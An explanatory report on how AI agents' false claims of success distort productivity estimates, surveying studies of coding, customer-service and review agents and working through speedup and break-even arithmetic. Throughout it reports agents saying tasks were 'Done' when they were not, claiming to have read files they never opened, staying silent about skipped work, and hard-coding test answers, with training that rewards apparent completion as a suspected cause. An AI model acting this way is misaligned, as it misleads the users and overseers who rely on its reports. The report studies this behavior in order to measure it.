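# How Unverified Success Claims Distort Measured Agent Productivity

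## What counts as success when an agent's productivity is measured?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a file editor, a command line or a web browser. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents slightly more broadly, as any AI system with tools that let it act. Programmers adopted agents first, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its public API. Most of the evidence on agent productivity also concerns code.

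When an agent stops, it usually leaves a work report, which is its own account of what it did and achieved and is normally its final message. Anyone estimating how much time or money agents save has to decide which tasks are finished, and the work report is the easiest evidence to get. But sometimes the report is wrong, and if a study counts an unfinished task as done because the agent said it was, the estimate includes savings that didn't occur.

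### Why people rely on the report

Most exchanges with an agent are short enough to watch. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026. The longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes, and a person who watches for that long loses much of the time that delegating the work should save.

Many developers do not watch their agents work. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers using their usual agents and identified a stage they call Wait, in which the developer leaves the agent running and turns to another agent, other work or, in one case, YouTube. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of whom never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked. One said, "The only thing that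 matters is the end: what did you do?" Afterwards, some skimmed the agent's summary of its changes, and some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

Still, developers do check the agent's work. Park and colleagues describe a separate Review stage in which people inspect the code, run tests and try out the feature, and one of Dhanorkar's interviewees read and approved every line. Those interviews date from July and August 2025 and mostly concern small tasks, which are easy to review at the end. In Anthropic's usage data, users seem to change how they supervise as they gain experience. The share of sessions in which they let Claude Code run without approving each step rose from roughly 20% among new users to more than 40% among those with 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

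Readers probably rely on an agent's report most when the task is long or the code is unfamiliar. Other agents that read the report also rely on it heavily. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that an agent resuming a long job in a fresh session depends on the record that the earlier session left.

### Productivity and the sources of estimates

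Productivity is output per unit of input. For agents, the useful measure is verified output per unit of human time or money. This is the number of tasks that a person or an automated check has confirmed as complete, without relying on the agent's word, divided by the hours people spent on them or by what they cost. Researchers often express time savings as a speedup, which is the time a task takes without AI divided by the human time it takes with AI. That human time should include the human part of cleanup, which is the human and machine time spent finding, diagnosing and repairing work that the agent reported as done. If a job takes an hour by hand and 15 minutes of human time with an agent, the speedup is 4, but if the user later spends 25 minutes on repairs, it falls to 1.5.

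Much of the research on agents measures something narrower than productivity. Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, reviewed 84 papers published between January 2023 and April 2025. Technical measures such as accuracy, speed or task success rate appeared in 83% of them, and economic measures in 30%. A success rate is part of a productivity estimate, but it leaves out the hours people spend instructing the agent and checking and repairing its work.

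Estimates of what agents save come from four kinds of source:

- In randomized studies, researchers assign people or tasks by lot to work with or without AI, and compare the times.
- Telemetry consists of the records that tools produce automatically during real work, such as commits (saved changes to code), reviews, tickets and session logs. Analysts use it to count how much work a team gets through.
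- Transcript studies infer success or time saved from conversations between users and agents, often with an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another model's work succeeded. Surveys ask the users themselves.
- Benchmarks set agents fixed tasks and score the results, often with an end-state check, which is a test of the resulting files, database or service that ignores what the agent said.

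Each of these needs a rule for when a task counts as done.

### Reported, accepted and verified success

Measurements of agent productivity commonly count one of three kinds of success. A reported success is a task the agent says it completed. An accepted success is a task whose result was accepted by a user, a reviewer or an automatic merge process, whether or not it was correct. A verified success is a task whose result passed a check against the task's requirements that did not rely on the agent's report.

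One coding session, which Yang and colleagues label r6748, shows how these can differ on a single task. It comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of real sessions from programmers who had agreed to public logging. The user wanted an agent to update a pull request, a proposed code change that a project's maintainers can review before merging it. The pull request conflicted with the code it was supposed to be merged into. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch (uploaded its version of the code under a name) and reported "Done". But the agent had created a new branch in the main repository, and the pull request took its content from a branch in the contributor's fork, a separate copy of the project, so it had not received the change.

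At that point the task was a reported success. The merge, the tests and the push were all real, and a measure based on commits and test results would have counted them. But the user saw that the pull request still had conflicts and questioned the report. The agent pushed again, which changed nothing, and eventually worked out that it had sent the work to the wrong repository. It then pushed the commit to the fork and confirmed that the pull request pointed to that commit and could merge cleanly. This check made the delivery a verified success because, although the agent ran it, the evidence came from the state of the pull request rather than the agent's account.

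If the user had believed "Done" and moved on, the same undelivered change would have counted as an accepted success. It would have been a hidden failure, meaning one that nobody has noticed when a study measures productivity. Whether a study catches such a failure depends partly on its follow-up window, the period after delivery during which researchers still look for defects and repairs. With no window, r6748 would be recorded as a finished task with no cleanup.

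Pull requests are often merged with little visible review. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), projects merged on average 34.5% of their agent-written pull requests without human review, compared with 30.5% of human-written ones. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), researchers inspected 364 merged agent pull requests by hand and found that 288 had no visible round of feedback and no changes by a reviewer. These records may understate the scrutiny, since a maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment, a possibility that *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) does not rule out. Merge counts are therefore a loose measure of output for both agents and people, and they make comparisons between the two misleading if more failures get through on one side than on the other.

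A high acceptance rate can mean that users are checking the agent's work less carefully. Baumann and colleagues found that in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, 65.0% of the code it produced ended up in the user's commits, compared with 55.9% in sessions where the person and agent wrote the code together. They could not tell whether the rate was higher because the agent's work was better or because the users were less careful.

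The word "verified" also covers checks of very different strength. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A language model read each transcript and judged whether the person had achieved what they set out to do. To count as a "verified success", a session also needed at least one hard signal, such as a matching commit, a passing test suite or explicit confirmation from the user. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached at least partial success 89% of the time and verified success 34% of the time, a difference that comes only from the rule for counting success, since both figures cover the same sessions.

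Even the stricter rule is weaker than a check against the requirements. In r6748, there was a commit and the tests passed, but the task was still undone, and Anthropic could not observe what happened to the work after a session ended. The rule also misses some successes, because a satisfied user may leave no hard signal if they close the window without comment, or if they wanted an explanation and had nothing to commit. Treating 34% as the true rate of useful work would therefore make agents look worse than they are.

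### False success and its neighbours

A false success is a reported success whose task the agent did not complete. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline's agent that tells a customer it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to their card, but the airline's database has no record of this. In an honest failure, the agent also leaves the task undone, but it says that it cannot make the change or hands the customer over to a person. The difference matters for measurement because, after an honest failure, somebody knows that the work remains and the task is not counted as finished.

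An agent overclaims when it reports work that its own record shows it did not do. This is a separate fault from false success, which one finds by comparing the report with the state of the world. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and then searched the logs for signs that each file had come into view. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as seen if the logs contained a single distinctive line from it. An agent that claimed a complete review but had missed some files altogether had overclaimed, however good its findings were. They put agents that skipped files without mentioning it in a separate category, because those agents had misled the user without stating anything false.

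An agent can therefore overclaim on a task that it got right. It may skip several files, say that it read them all, and still report every defect that matters. A report on sound work can also contain a mistake. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent created and committed four new to-do files, then reported 14 pending items when there were 10. An agent can also produce a false success without inventing any step. One agent rebuilt a plugin and tested its start-up against a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test passed, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

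*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the problems that developers raised in 20,574 real sessions. It separated faulty implementation, where the agent attempts the right task but writes incorrect code, from inaccurate self-reporting, where the agent claims that partial or unverified work is complete. If an agent says that it has changed a date parser but not tested it, the report is true even if the parser has a bug, whereas calling the same parser "fixed and working" would be a false success. The two problems occurred in the same sessions somewhat more often than chance would predict, which is unsurprising, since an agent can easily misreport a bug it has missed. The data include only problems that developers noticed and objected to, so they omit hidden failures.

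An agent might instead cheat on a test by writing code that returns the expected answers for the test's inputs and does nothing useful otherwise. The fault then lies in the check, and the agent's report may be candid about the trick. A study that relies on that check will record a verified success even though the agent produced no usable work. Advani also distinguishes "corrupt success", a term from Cao and colleagues for cases where the agent reaches the right final state but breaks a procedure on the way, for instance by skipping a required policy check. Such a case counts as output only if the procedure was not one of the task's requirements. If it was, checking the final state alone cannot verify the task.

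None of these definitions requires an intent to deceive. Smyth and colleagues did not instruct or pressure their agents to lie, and their criterion can be applied without guessing at motives. A false success claim causes the same error in a productivity estimate whether the agent misread a log or has learned to sound as if it has finished.

An unchecked claim may still be true. Yang and colleagues counted claims that went beyond the evidence as unfaithful, but noted that unsupported claims are not necessarily untrue. They identified no unfaithful claims in 273 of the 435 reports they sampled. That share is not a success rate, because an accurate report can describe unfinished work, but a study that threw out every unchecked "Done" would probably discard a lot of real output.

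## How often do agents report success they have not achieved?

Published rates of false success claims range from about 5% to about 80%, in large part because studies use different denominators. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and completes 80. It reports success on all 80, and also on 10 of the 20 it fails. It has then misreported 50% of its failures, but only 11% of its success claims (10 of 90) are false. The first figure measures how often the agent reports a failure as a success. The second matters more for a productivity estimate, because it is the share of tasks reported as finished that were not.

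Few studies measure the second figure directly, though some publish enough detail to work it out.

### False claims in real coding sessions

The 435 reports that Yang and colleagues annotated come closest to a sample of ordinary work. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat and took one report from each of the 467 sessions that had one. They then excluded 32 reports that fell outside the study's scope or whose status remained unclear. One author compared each remaining report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and a second author checked the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it contradicted the records or went beyond them, but not merely because a test was absent. By this standard, 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 contained exactly one and 57 contained three or more.

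This figure counts unfaithful reports, which are not always false claims of success. For example, one report said a list had "infinite scroll" when the page had a "Load more" button, but many users would still consider that list finished. The figure may also undercount faulty reports, because claims that the records could not settle did not count as unfaithful. Yang and colleagues present it as a description of their sample, drawn from early adopters working in public repositories, and not as an estimate for all coding agents.

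To see what kinds of false claim agents make, they turned to a separate set of cases in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had then admitted the problem. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories, with a few claims in more than one:

- Overstated task success accounted for 235 claims (69.3%). In one case an agent updated a form, passed a build and reported that all changes were in place, but other controls on the same page still lacked the dropdown that the user had asked for.
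- Misreported observations accounted for 45 (13.3%). One agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line stating that it had checked 236 files, and then reported "All clean". That line appears whether or not the checker finds errors, and a later run found one.
- Faulty technical explanations accounted for 42 (12.4%). An agent investigating silent audio presented one possible cause as an established fact.
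- Misattributed evidence accounted for 28 (8.3%). After pushing a fix, an agent reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health check referred to an older version and the new build had not started.

In 110 claims within the largest category, the agent said the work was complete when a required part was missing. In another 71, the agent promised behavior that failed under some condition. For instance, one agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the findings, but the page still requested 100. In 56 claims, the agent treated a real intermediate result, such as a passing test, as proof of something the test had not covered. Most of these agents had done some real work, which is partly why their reports are hard to doubt.

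Multiplying 37.24% by 69.3% (about 26%) does not reliably estimate the share of reports that overstate success, because the two percentages come from different samples and the second covers only errors that a user noticed and an agent conceded. Users probably notice a broken feature more readily than a wrong explanation of an old bug, so overstated successes may be overrepresented among the conceded errors.

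Those admitted cases came from the larger collection that Tang and colleagues assembled. In that collection, inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% (about 3,640) of the 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. The percentage can't be applied to the 20,574 sessions, since many had no objections and others had several. The count also excludes hidden failures.

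The share of episodes that involved inaccurate self-reporting rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but the number of episodes per user message fell over the same months, so false reports did not necessarily become more common. The rise is not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues analyze agents in code editors and agents on the command line separately. Command-line agents had the higher share (26.66% compared with 20.36%) and supplied more of the later data, which may account for part of the trend.

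### From failed tasks to false success claims

Benchmarks allow a more direct count, because a program can check whether each task succeeded. Advani analyzed 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, by agents built on eight model families. The benchmark compares the final state of the simulated company's database with the correct state. The agents passed this test in 8,146 runs and failed it in 1,730.

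Advani then sorted the failures by the agent's closing message, using text patterns that matched phrases such as "successfully" or "unable to process". The agent claimed success in 616 failures and admitted failure in another 753. The other 361 messages matched both the success and failure patterns, or neither. A human reader agreed with the classification of 91.5% of 200 failures sampled from the first two groups.

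Agents therefore claimed success in 35.6% of their failures. But they failed only 17.5% of the tasks, so genuine successes far outnumber the false ones. If the agents claimed all 8,146 of their real successes, they made 8,762 success claims altogether, and 616 of those, or 7.0%, were false. More generally, let *f* be the share of tasks that the agent fails, *p* the share of those failures that it claims as successes, and *q* the share of real successes that it claims. Then:

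false share of success claims = *fp* / (*fp* + (1 − *f*)*q*)

Here *f* is 0.175, *p* is 0.356 and *q* is assumed to be 1, which gives 0.070. If the agents had failed half of the tasks and reported the same share of their failures as successes, 26% of their success claims would have been false. Success claims can therefore be less reliable on harder tasks even when the agent is no more likely to misreport a failure.

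The assumption about *q* has little effect. If agents had claimed only 88% of their real successes, the result would be 7.9%. The unclear messages matter more, because counting all 361 as success claims would raise it to 10.7%. The kind of task matters more still:

| tau2-bench domain | Runs | Failures | Failures claimed as successes | Success claims that were false, if agents claimed every success |
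|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | about 7% |

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. In telecom, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, and agents admitted failure in 79% of the tasks they failed. Advani hypothesizes that an independent check may suppress false claims, but tau2-bench has only one domain with such a check, and that domain differs from the others in other ways. Telecom supplied 41% of the runs. Without it, the overall share of false success claims would be nearly 12%.

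Models also differed widely. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failed runs and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in the failed runs that Advani inspected, it reasoned that the action should have worked and did not check whether it had.

Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents operate simulated apps such as email, payments and shopping. When an agent finishes, it records "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Two of the four agent designs recorded success every time they finished, whatever the result, and Advani excluded them, along with runs that recorded nothing. In the other two designs, agents recorded success in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs, or 75.8%.

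Those two designs recorded success 2,014 times, so about 71% of their success claims were false. That is ten times the tau2-bench figure, although the share of failures that agents claimed as successes was only about twice as high. The rates differ so much mainly because the AppWorld agents rarely succeeded. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are far behind current models, so 71% is a poor guide to what agents do now.

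For newer models, *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of false success claims without assuming anything about *q*. The agents wrote code to control a simulated two-armed robot and could end each attempt by stating whether they had succeeded. A hidden program then checked what had happened to the objects. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, failed 20 of 75 attempts and claimed success in three of those failures. It made 57 success claims in total, so 5% were false. Claude Opus 5 did worse in both set-ups tested, with 27% of its success claims false in each (13 of 49 and 11 of 41).

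The agents claimed between 88% and 98% of their real successes, which supports the assumption in the tau2-bench calculation, at least for agents that have to give an explicit verdict. But the counts are small. Opus 5 ran out of time or tool calls before giving a verdict in 11 failures in one set-up and 18 in the other, and nobody knows what it would have claimed. Because the agents judged the result from camera images and robot feedback, some of their false claims may be perception errors that would not occur in office work or programming.

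### Claims about work that the agent skipped

A check of the final state cannot always show whether the agent did everything it says it did. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Nolan (2026) reports a case described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user asked Claude Code to go through 80 files, flag the issues and fix what it could. Claude Code reported that all 80 were done, but it had opened only 11.

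That is a second-hand anecdote, but Smyth and colleagues found the same behavior under controlled conditions with OverclaimBench. They gave agents five review jobs, such as auditing a billing service for security flaws or turning a software team's backlog into a plan. Each job involved 100 to 519 documents, which together were short enough for the models to handle at once. Twelve models attempted each job 20 times, except for three jobs that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

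In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file entirely unread. It falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of these runs, did not mention the unread files in 213, and admitted to them in the other 152. Smyth and colleagues call the first two kinds of report misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, or 55% of all runs.

The share of incomplete reviews that agents reported misleadingly ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Models also misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 left files unread in 82 runs. It falsely claimed a complete review in eight of them and did not mention the unread files in 54. A study that counted only explicit false claims would rank it among the most honest models. Counting omissions as misleading seems fair because the prompts asked agents to explain how they had scoped the review.

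These rates apply to long and tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues used large document collections and scattered the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. They developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus. But their rule for what counts as reading is lenient. In 17.8% of the runs in which an agent opened every file, it saw less than half of the lines.

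To find out whether the skipped files mattered, the researchers planted one to four defects in each job. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete. Part of this contrast comes from differences between the jobs. In the mathematical proof review, for example, defects were harder to spot and agents admitted gaps more often. A more direct comparison is that agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence, and only 1.8% of the others.

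Smyth and colleagues also tested the effect of subagents, which are additional agents that each take on part of a job. Six models did 600 reviews with subagents forbidden and 600 with subagents required. With subagents, the number of misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183, so a user was less likely to be misled. Agents also reported more of the planted defects, 69.6% compared with 49.9%. However, an incomplete review was less likely to come with a warning, as the misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Taken alone, that rise would suggest that delegation makes agents less honest, but it doesn't reflect the drop in incomplete reviews from 342 to 195.

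*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also compared reports with the agent's own record, but on jobs that could take many hours. Coding agents were asked to build a new agent from a written description or to improve an existing one, and they produced 61 final reports. The record contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion (22.5%) and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Such admissions therefore look reliable, although with only 21 cases their true error rate could still be as high as about 13%.

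In one of the nine, an agent reported that its final program produced the required output on both example cases, but it had never run that version. In another, the agent described its web-research tool as complete and validated, with every citation resolving, although it had received feedback one round earlier that the citations did not match.

Wang and colleagues counted a report as unsupported only if the agent's own record contradicted it, so failure on hidden tests was not enough. The coding agents built 50 agents from scratch and claimed completion in 23 of the final reports, but only three of the 50 agents they built scored above 50 out of 100 on those tests. At least 20 of the 23 reports were therefore about an agent that scored 50 or less, yet Wang and colleagues counted only six as contradicted. Most of the 23 claims would probably count as false successes if judged by whether the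 job was done.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI test for

Anthropic and OpenAI both check their own models for false claims of success. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards for its Claude 5 models. System cards are documents in which AI companies describe a model's safety tests and known weaknesses. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors the company looked for in coding traffic.

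These categories overlap but are not interchangeable. For example, a claim that an agent relays without checking may turn out to be true, so it is not necessarily a false completion claim. A company's test tasks also differ from its real traffic, where users choose the work and failures may go undetected.

OpenAI has acknowledged the problem since at least 2025. Nolan quotes the company admitting that Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have finished extremely difficult or impossible programming tasks, such as modifying code that did not exist.

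### Why agents might overclaim

One hypothesis is that training rewards agents for appearing to finish. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader cannot tell whether the agent did the work, a convincing false report of success scores as high as a true one, and a report that the work is incomplete may score lower.

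Smyth and colleagues also describe a case in which the grader makes no mistakes. If the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does the work it reports, training never distinguishes doing the work from saying that it is done. The difference would appear only later, when users assign jobs long enough that finishing takes much more effort than claiming to have finished.

They did not test either version, but there is some evidence for the general idea. OpenAI's earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues also cite research in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. Tang and colleagues offer a related explanation for the trend in their data. Tests can measure whether code works, but honest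 reporting is harder to measure and so harder to reward. But the trend is weak evidence because the mix of agents changed so much.

OpenAI tried to correct o3's behavior by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. Yet 93.6% of the later GPT-5.6 models' incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading. Perhaps the training taught models to admit that a task is impossible but not that they skipped part of a tedious one. Determining whether the correction helped would require comparing the same models trained with and without it.

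In Advani's AppWorld data, agents claimed success in 88.2% of their failures at the easiest level and 70.1% at the hardest. One might expect the opposite if agents overclaim because finishing a task takes a lot of work. A possible reason for the pattern is that failures on easy tasks are subtle, so the agent doesn't notice them.

Some false claims may be ordinary mistakes. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a flawed mathematical proof and asked it to sign off on the proof. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step correctly and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The researchers suspect, but did not establish, that it recognized a familiar proof and reconstructed it instead of reading the version in the file. A similar failure to check could explain many of the cases in which an agent concluded from a passing test that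 a whole feature worked. That explanation is less convincing when an agent says it read a file that its own record shows it never opened.

Pressure to save money may explain why agents skip work. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders used to favor long answers, which are expensive to produce. Developers then pushed models to be concise, and if they push too far, models quietly do less than users asked. That pressure does not explain why an agent would claim to have done everything.

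An experiment could separate these explanations by training otherwise identical models, some with graders that see the full record of the work and others with graders that see only the final report. If the models graded only on their reports overclaimed more on the same tasks, the reward would be at least part of the cause. That would be worrying for productivity research, because false reports would then be most common on work that is hard to check, where studies are also most likely to rely on the agent's own report.

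### Why an average would be meaningless

In AgentSWE, the agent's own record contradicts 22.5% of completion claims. Tang and colleagues found that 22.58% of the developer objections they collected concern the agent's account of its work. The similarity is a coincidence, and averaging the two rates would be meaningless because they are shares of different things.

Even rates with the same denominator can differ because some agents fail more often than others. In tau2-bench, 7% of success claims are false, compared with 71% in AppWorld. The tau2-bench figure assumes that agents claimed every real success. Neither figure would apply to a company whose agents fail more or less often.

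| Source | Out of | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 435 work reports from real coding sessions | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues | 339 claims that agents admitted were inaccurate or unsupported | Overstated success | 69% |
| Tang and colleagues | 16,118 problems that developers raised | Inaccurate self-reporting | 23% |
| Smyth and colleagues | 774 reviews with at least one unread file | False claim of a complete review, or silence about the gap | 80% |
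| Smyth and colleagues | All 1,140 reviews | False claim of a complete review, or silence about the gap | 55% |
| Advani, tau2-bench | 1,730 failed tasks | Agent claimed success | 36% |
| Advani, tau2-bench | 8,762 success claims | Task had failed | 7% |
| Advani, AppWorld | 1,879 failed tasks with a recorded status | Agent claimed success | 76% |
| Advani, AppWorld | 2,014 success claims | Task had failed | 71% |
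| Wang and colleagues | 40 final reports asserting completion | Agent's own record contradicted the report | 23% |
| Lyu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | 57 success claims | Robot task had failed | 5% |
| Lyu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 90 success claims across two set-ups | Robot task had failed | 27% |

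## How does a false report change a productivity estimate?

Simple arithmetic shows how much false reports of success inflate an estimate of the time or money an agent saves. The numbers below are hypothetical, except for the rates credited to particular studies.

### The time an agent really saves

Suppose a company gives an agent many similar tasks, each of which takes *h* minutes by hand. With the agent, a person spends *a* minutes on handling, such as writing instructions and reading the work report. The agent reports success on a share *q* of the tasks, and a person does the others by hand. A share *f* of the reported successes are false, and each of those takes *L* minutes to repair once the problem surfaces. The average for each task is then:

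human time = *a* + (1 − *q*)*h* + *qfL*

Here *q* and *f* have new meanings, and *f* is now the share of success claims that are false, not the share of tasks the agent failed. Some benchmarks report both rates that the formula needs. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), a study of agents that produce computer-aided designs, reports a "claim rate", which is *q*, and a "claim precision", which is 1 − *f*.

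Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, or 10 minutes of handling with the agent. The agent reports success on 90% of tasks, 30% of those reports are false, and each false report leads to a later repair that takes 90 minutes. Out of 100 tasks, the agent reports 90 as done, but 27 of those are not. An analyst who believes the reports counts 10 minutes of handling per task, plus an average of 6 minutes for the 10% of tasks that people did by hand. That makes 16 minutes per task and a speedup of 3.75. The 27 repairs add an average of 24.3 minutes, so the true time is 40.3 minutes per task and the true speedup is about 1.5. The agent saves 19.7 minutes per task, less than half of the 44 it appears to save.

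Most of that gap comes from the agent's failure to do the work, and the rest from hiding the failure. If the agent had admitted all 27 failures, people would have done those tasks by hand at 60 minutes each. The average across all tasks would have been 32.2 minutes, for a speedup of 1.9. The false reports added 8.1 minutes per task, because a late repair takes longer than doing the job by hand. People would have spent the other 16.2 minutes anyway, but an honest agent would have made them visible. If late repairs took only 60 minutes, false reports would add no more time than admitted failures, but they would still distort the estimate.

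In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) examined 171 software projects and found that fixing a problem in a later phase did not consistently take more effort. Those projects predate agents, but the finding is a reason to measure *L* instead of assuming that it is large.

The next table changes only *f* in the example, using values from the studies of how often agents misreport. Those studies used different tasks from the one imagined here, so the table shows only how sensitive the result is to *f*.

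| False share of success claims | Where the rate comes from | Human minutes per task | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No false reports | 16 | 3.75 |
| 5% | Lyu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 3.0 |
| 7% | Advani, tau2-bench | 22 | 2.8 |
| 27% | Lyu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 38 | 1.6 |
| 30% | Worked example | 40 | 1.5 |
| 71% | Advani, AppWorld | 74 | 0.8 |

The table leaves out the 37% rate from Yang and colleagues, because it counts unfaithful reports and not false successes.

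The distortion gets worse as agents need less attention. If better tools cut handling from 10 minutes to 2, the apparent speedup doubles from 3.75 to 7.5, but the true speedup rises only from 1.5 to 1.9 because repairs take as long as before. Even if the agent needed no handling and reported success every time, the true speedup in this example would be only 2.2 (60 divided by 30% of 90).

### When the agent stops saving time

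The agent breaks even when the average human time equals *h*. Solving for the false share gives:

break-even *f* = (*qh* − *a*) / (*qL*)

In the example, the company would do better without the agent if more than 44/81, or about 54%, of its success claims were false.

Agents can falsely report success in most of their runs on hard tasks. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on websites deliberately altered to make tasks harder. Four of the six text-based agents marked nearly every run as complete, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. In one failed run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message and finished without checking the order's status. Because the tasks were made harder on purpose, these rates are weak evidence about ordinary browsing.

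A company may know how long its mistakes take to repair better than it knows how often they happen. It can then solve the same equation for *L*, which gives (*qh* − *a*) / (*qf*), or about 163 minutes in the example. The agent saves time as long as the average late repair takes less than that. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) proposes reporting a figure of this kind, the "break-even defect cost", with every claim of time saved, so that readers can compare it with their own estimate of repair time.

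### When a check is worth its time

Now suppose that a person spends *v* minutes checking each reported success. The check catches a share *c* of the false ones, and each of those takes *e* minutes to repair. The others surface later and take *L* minutes, as before:

human time = *a* + (1 − *q*)*h* + *q*[*v* + *f*(*ce* + (1 − *c*)*L*)]

Suppose the check takes 10 minutes and catches two thirds of the false reports, and early repairs take 60 minutes while late ones take 180. Without the check, the average task takes 64.6 minutes, a speedup of 0.93, so using the agent wastes time. With the check, the average task takes 52 minutes, a speedup of 1.15.

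Checking pays when it prevents more late repair than it takes:

*v* < *fc*(*L* − *e*), or *L* > *e* + *v*/(*fc*)

With these values, checking saves time only if a late repair takes more than 110 minutes. At the earlier figure of 90 minutes, checking would lower the speedup from 1.49 to 1.37. The threshold also depends on how often the agent misreports. If only 7% of its claims were false, the threshold would rise to about 274 minutes, because the checker would spend most of the time confirming good work.

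Manufacturers have long faced this choice. The quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming proposed a tipping point between inspecting nothing and inspecting everything, based on comparing the cost of inspecting an item with the damage done by a bad one (Michel Baudin's blog, 2017). *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds a similarly abrupt shift in a formal model of office work, where a small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can change whether it is best to do the task by hand, delegate it with a check or delegate it without one.

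People can also check for more or less time. Lijo borrows from search theory the assumption that each additional minute of checking catches the same fraction of the errors still undetected. If 10 minutes catches two thirds, 20 minutes catches eight ninths. In the example with 180-minute repairs, doubling the check from 10 to 20 minutes would raise the average from 52 minutes to 53.8, because the extra checking would take slightly more time than it saved.

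A check can also reject good work. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) had a language model review the last few messages of customer-service runs in tau2-bench. It rejected 83 of 137 failed runs (61%) but also 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). If the 10-minute check had the same false-alarm rate and each false alarm took 10 minutes to clear up, the threshold would rise from 110 minutes to about 116. If people redid the rejected work from scratch, it would rise to about 146.

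The automated check in that experiment added less than one cent per run. Zhang and colleagues also derive a break-even loss by subtracting the value of any extra successes from the added cost of a check, then dividing the result by the reduction in accepted failures. Their verifier cut accepted failures by 48 percentage points, so if it left the success rate unchanged, it would save money whenever an accepted failure cost more than about two cents. But this estimate leaves out the work of handling false alarms. The verifier also runs after the agent has acted, so *e* may have to include reversing a refund or a cancellation.

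*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) shows how much checking every output can change a productivity estimate. In the subset of OpenAI's benchmark used for this estimate, professional tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, and GPT-5 produced its deliverables about 90 times faster. Patwardhan and colleagues then assumed that an expert would spend 109 minutes reviewing each deliverable and would redo the task unless the model's version was better than a human's, which it was 39% of the time. The speedup fell to 1.12, or 1.39 if the expert could keep asking for new attempts. The cost ratio fell from 474 to 1.18, or 1.63 with repeated attempts.

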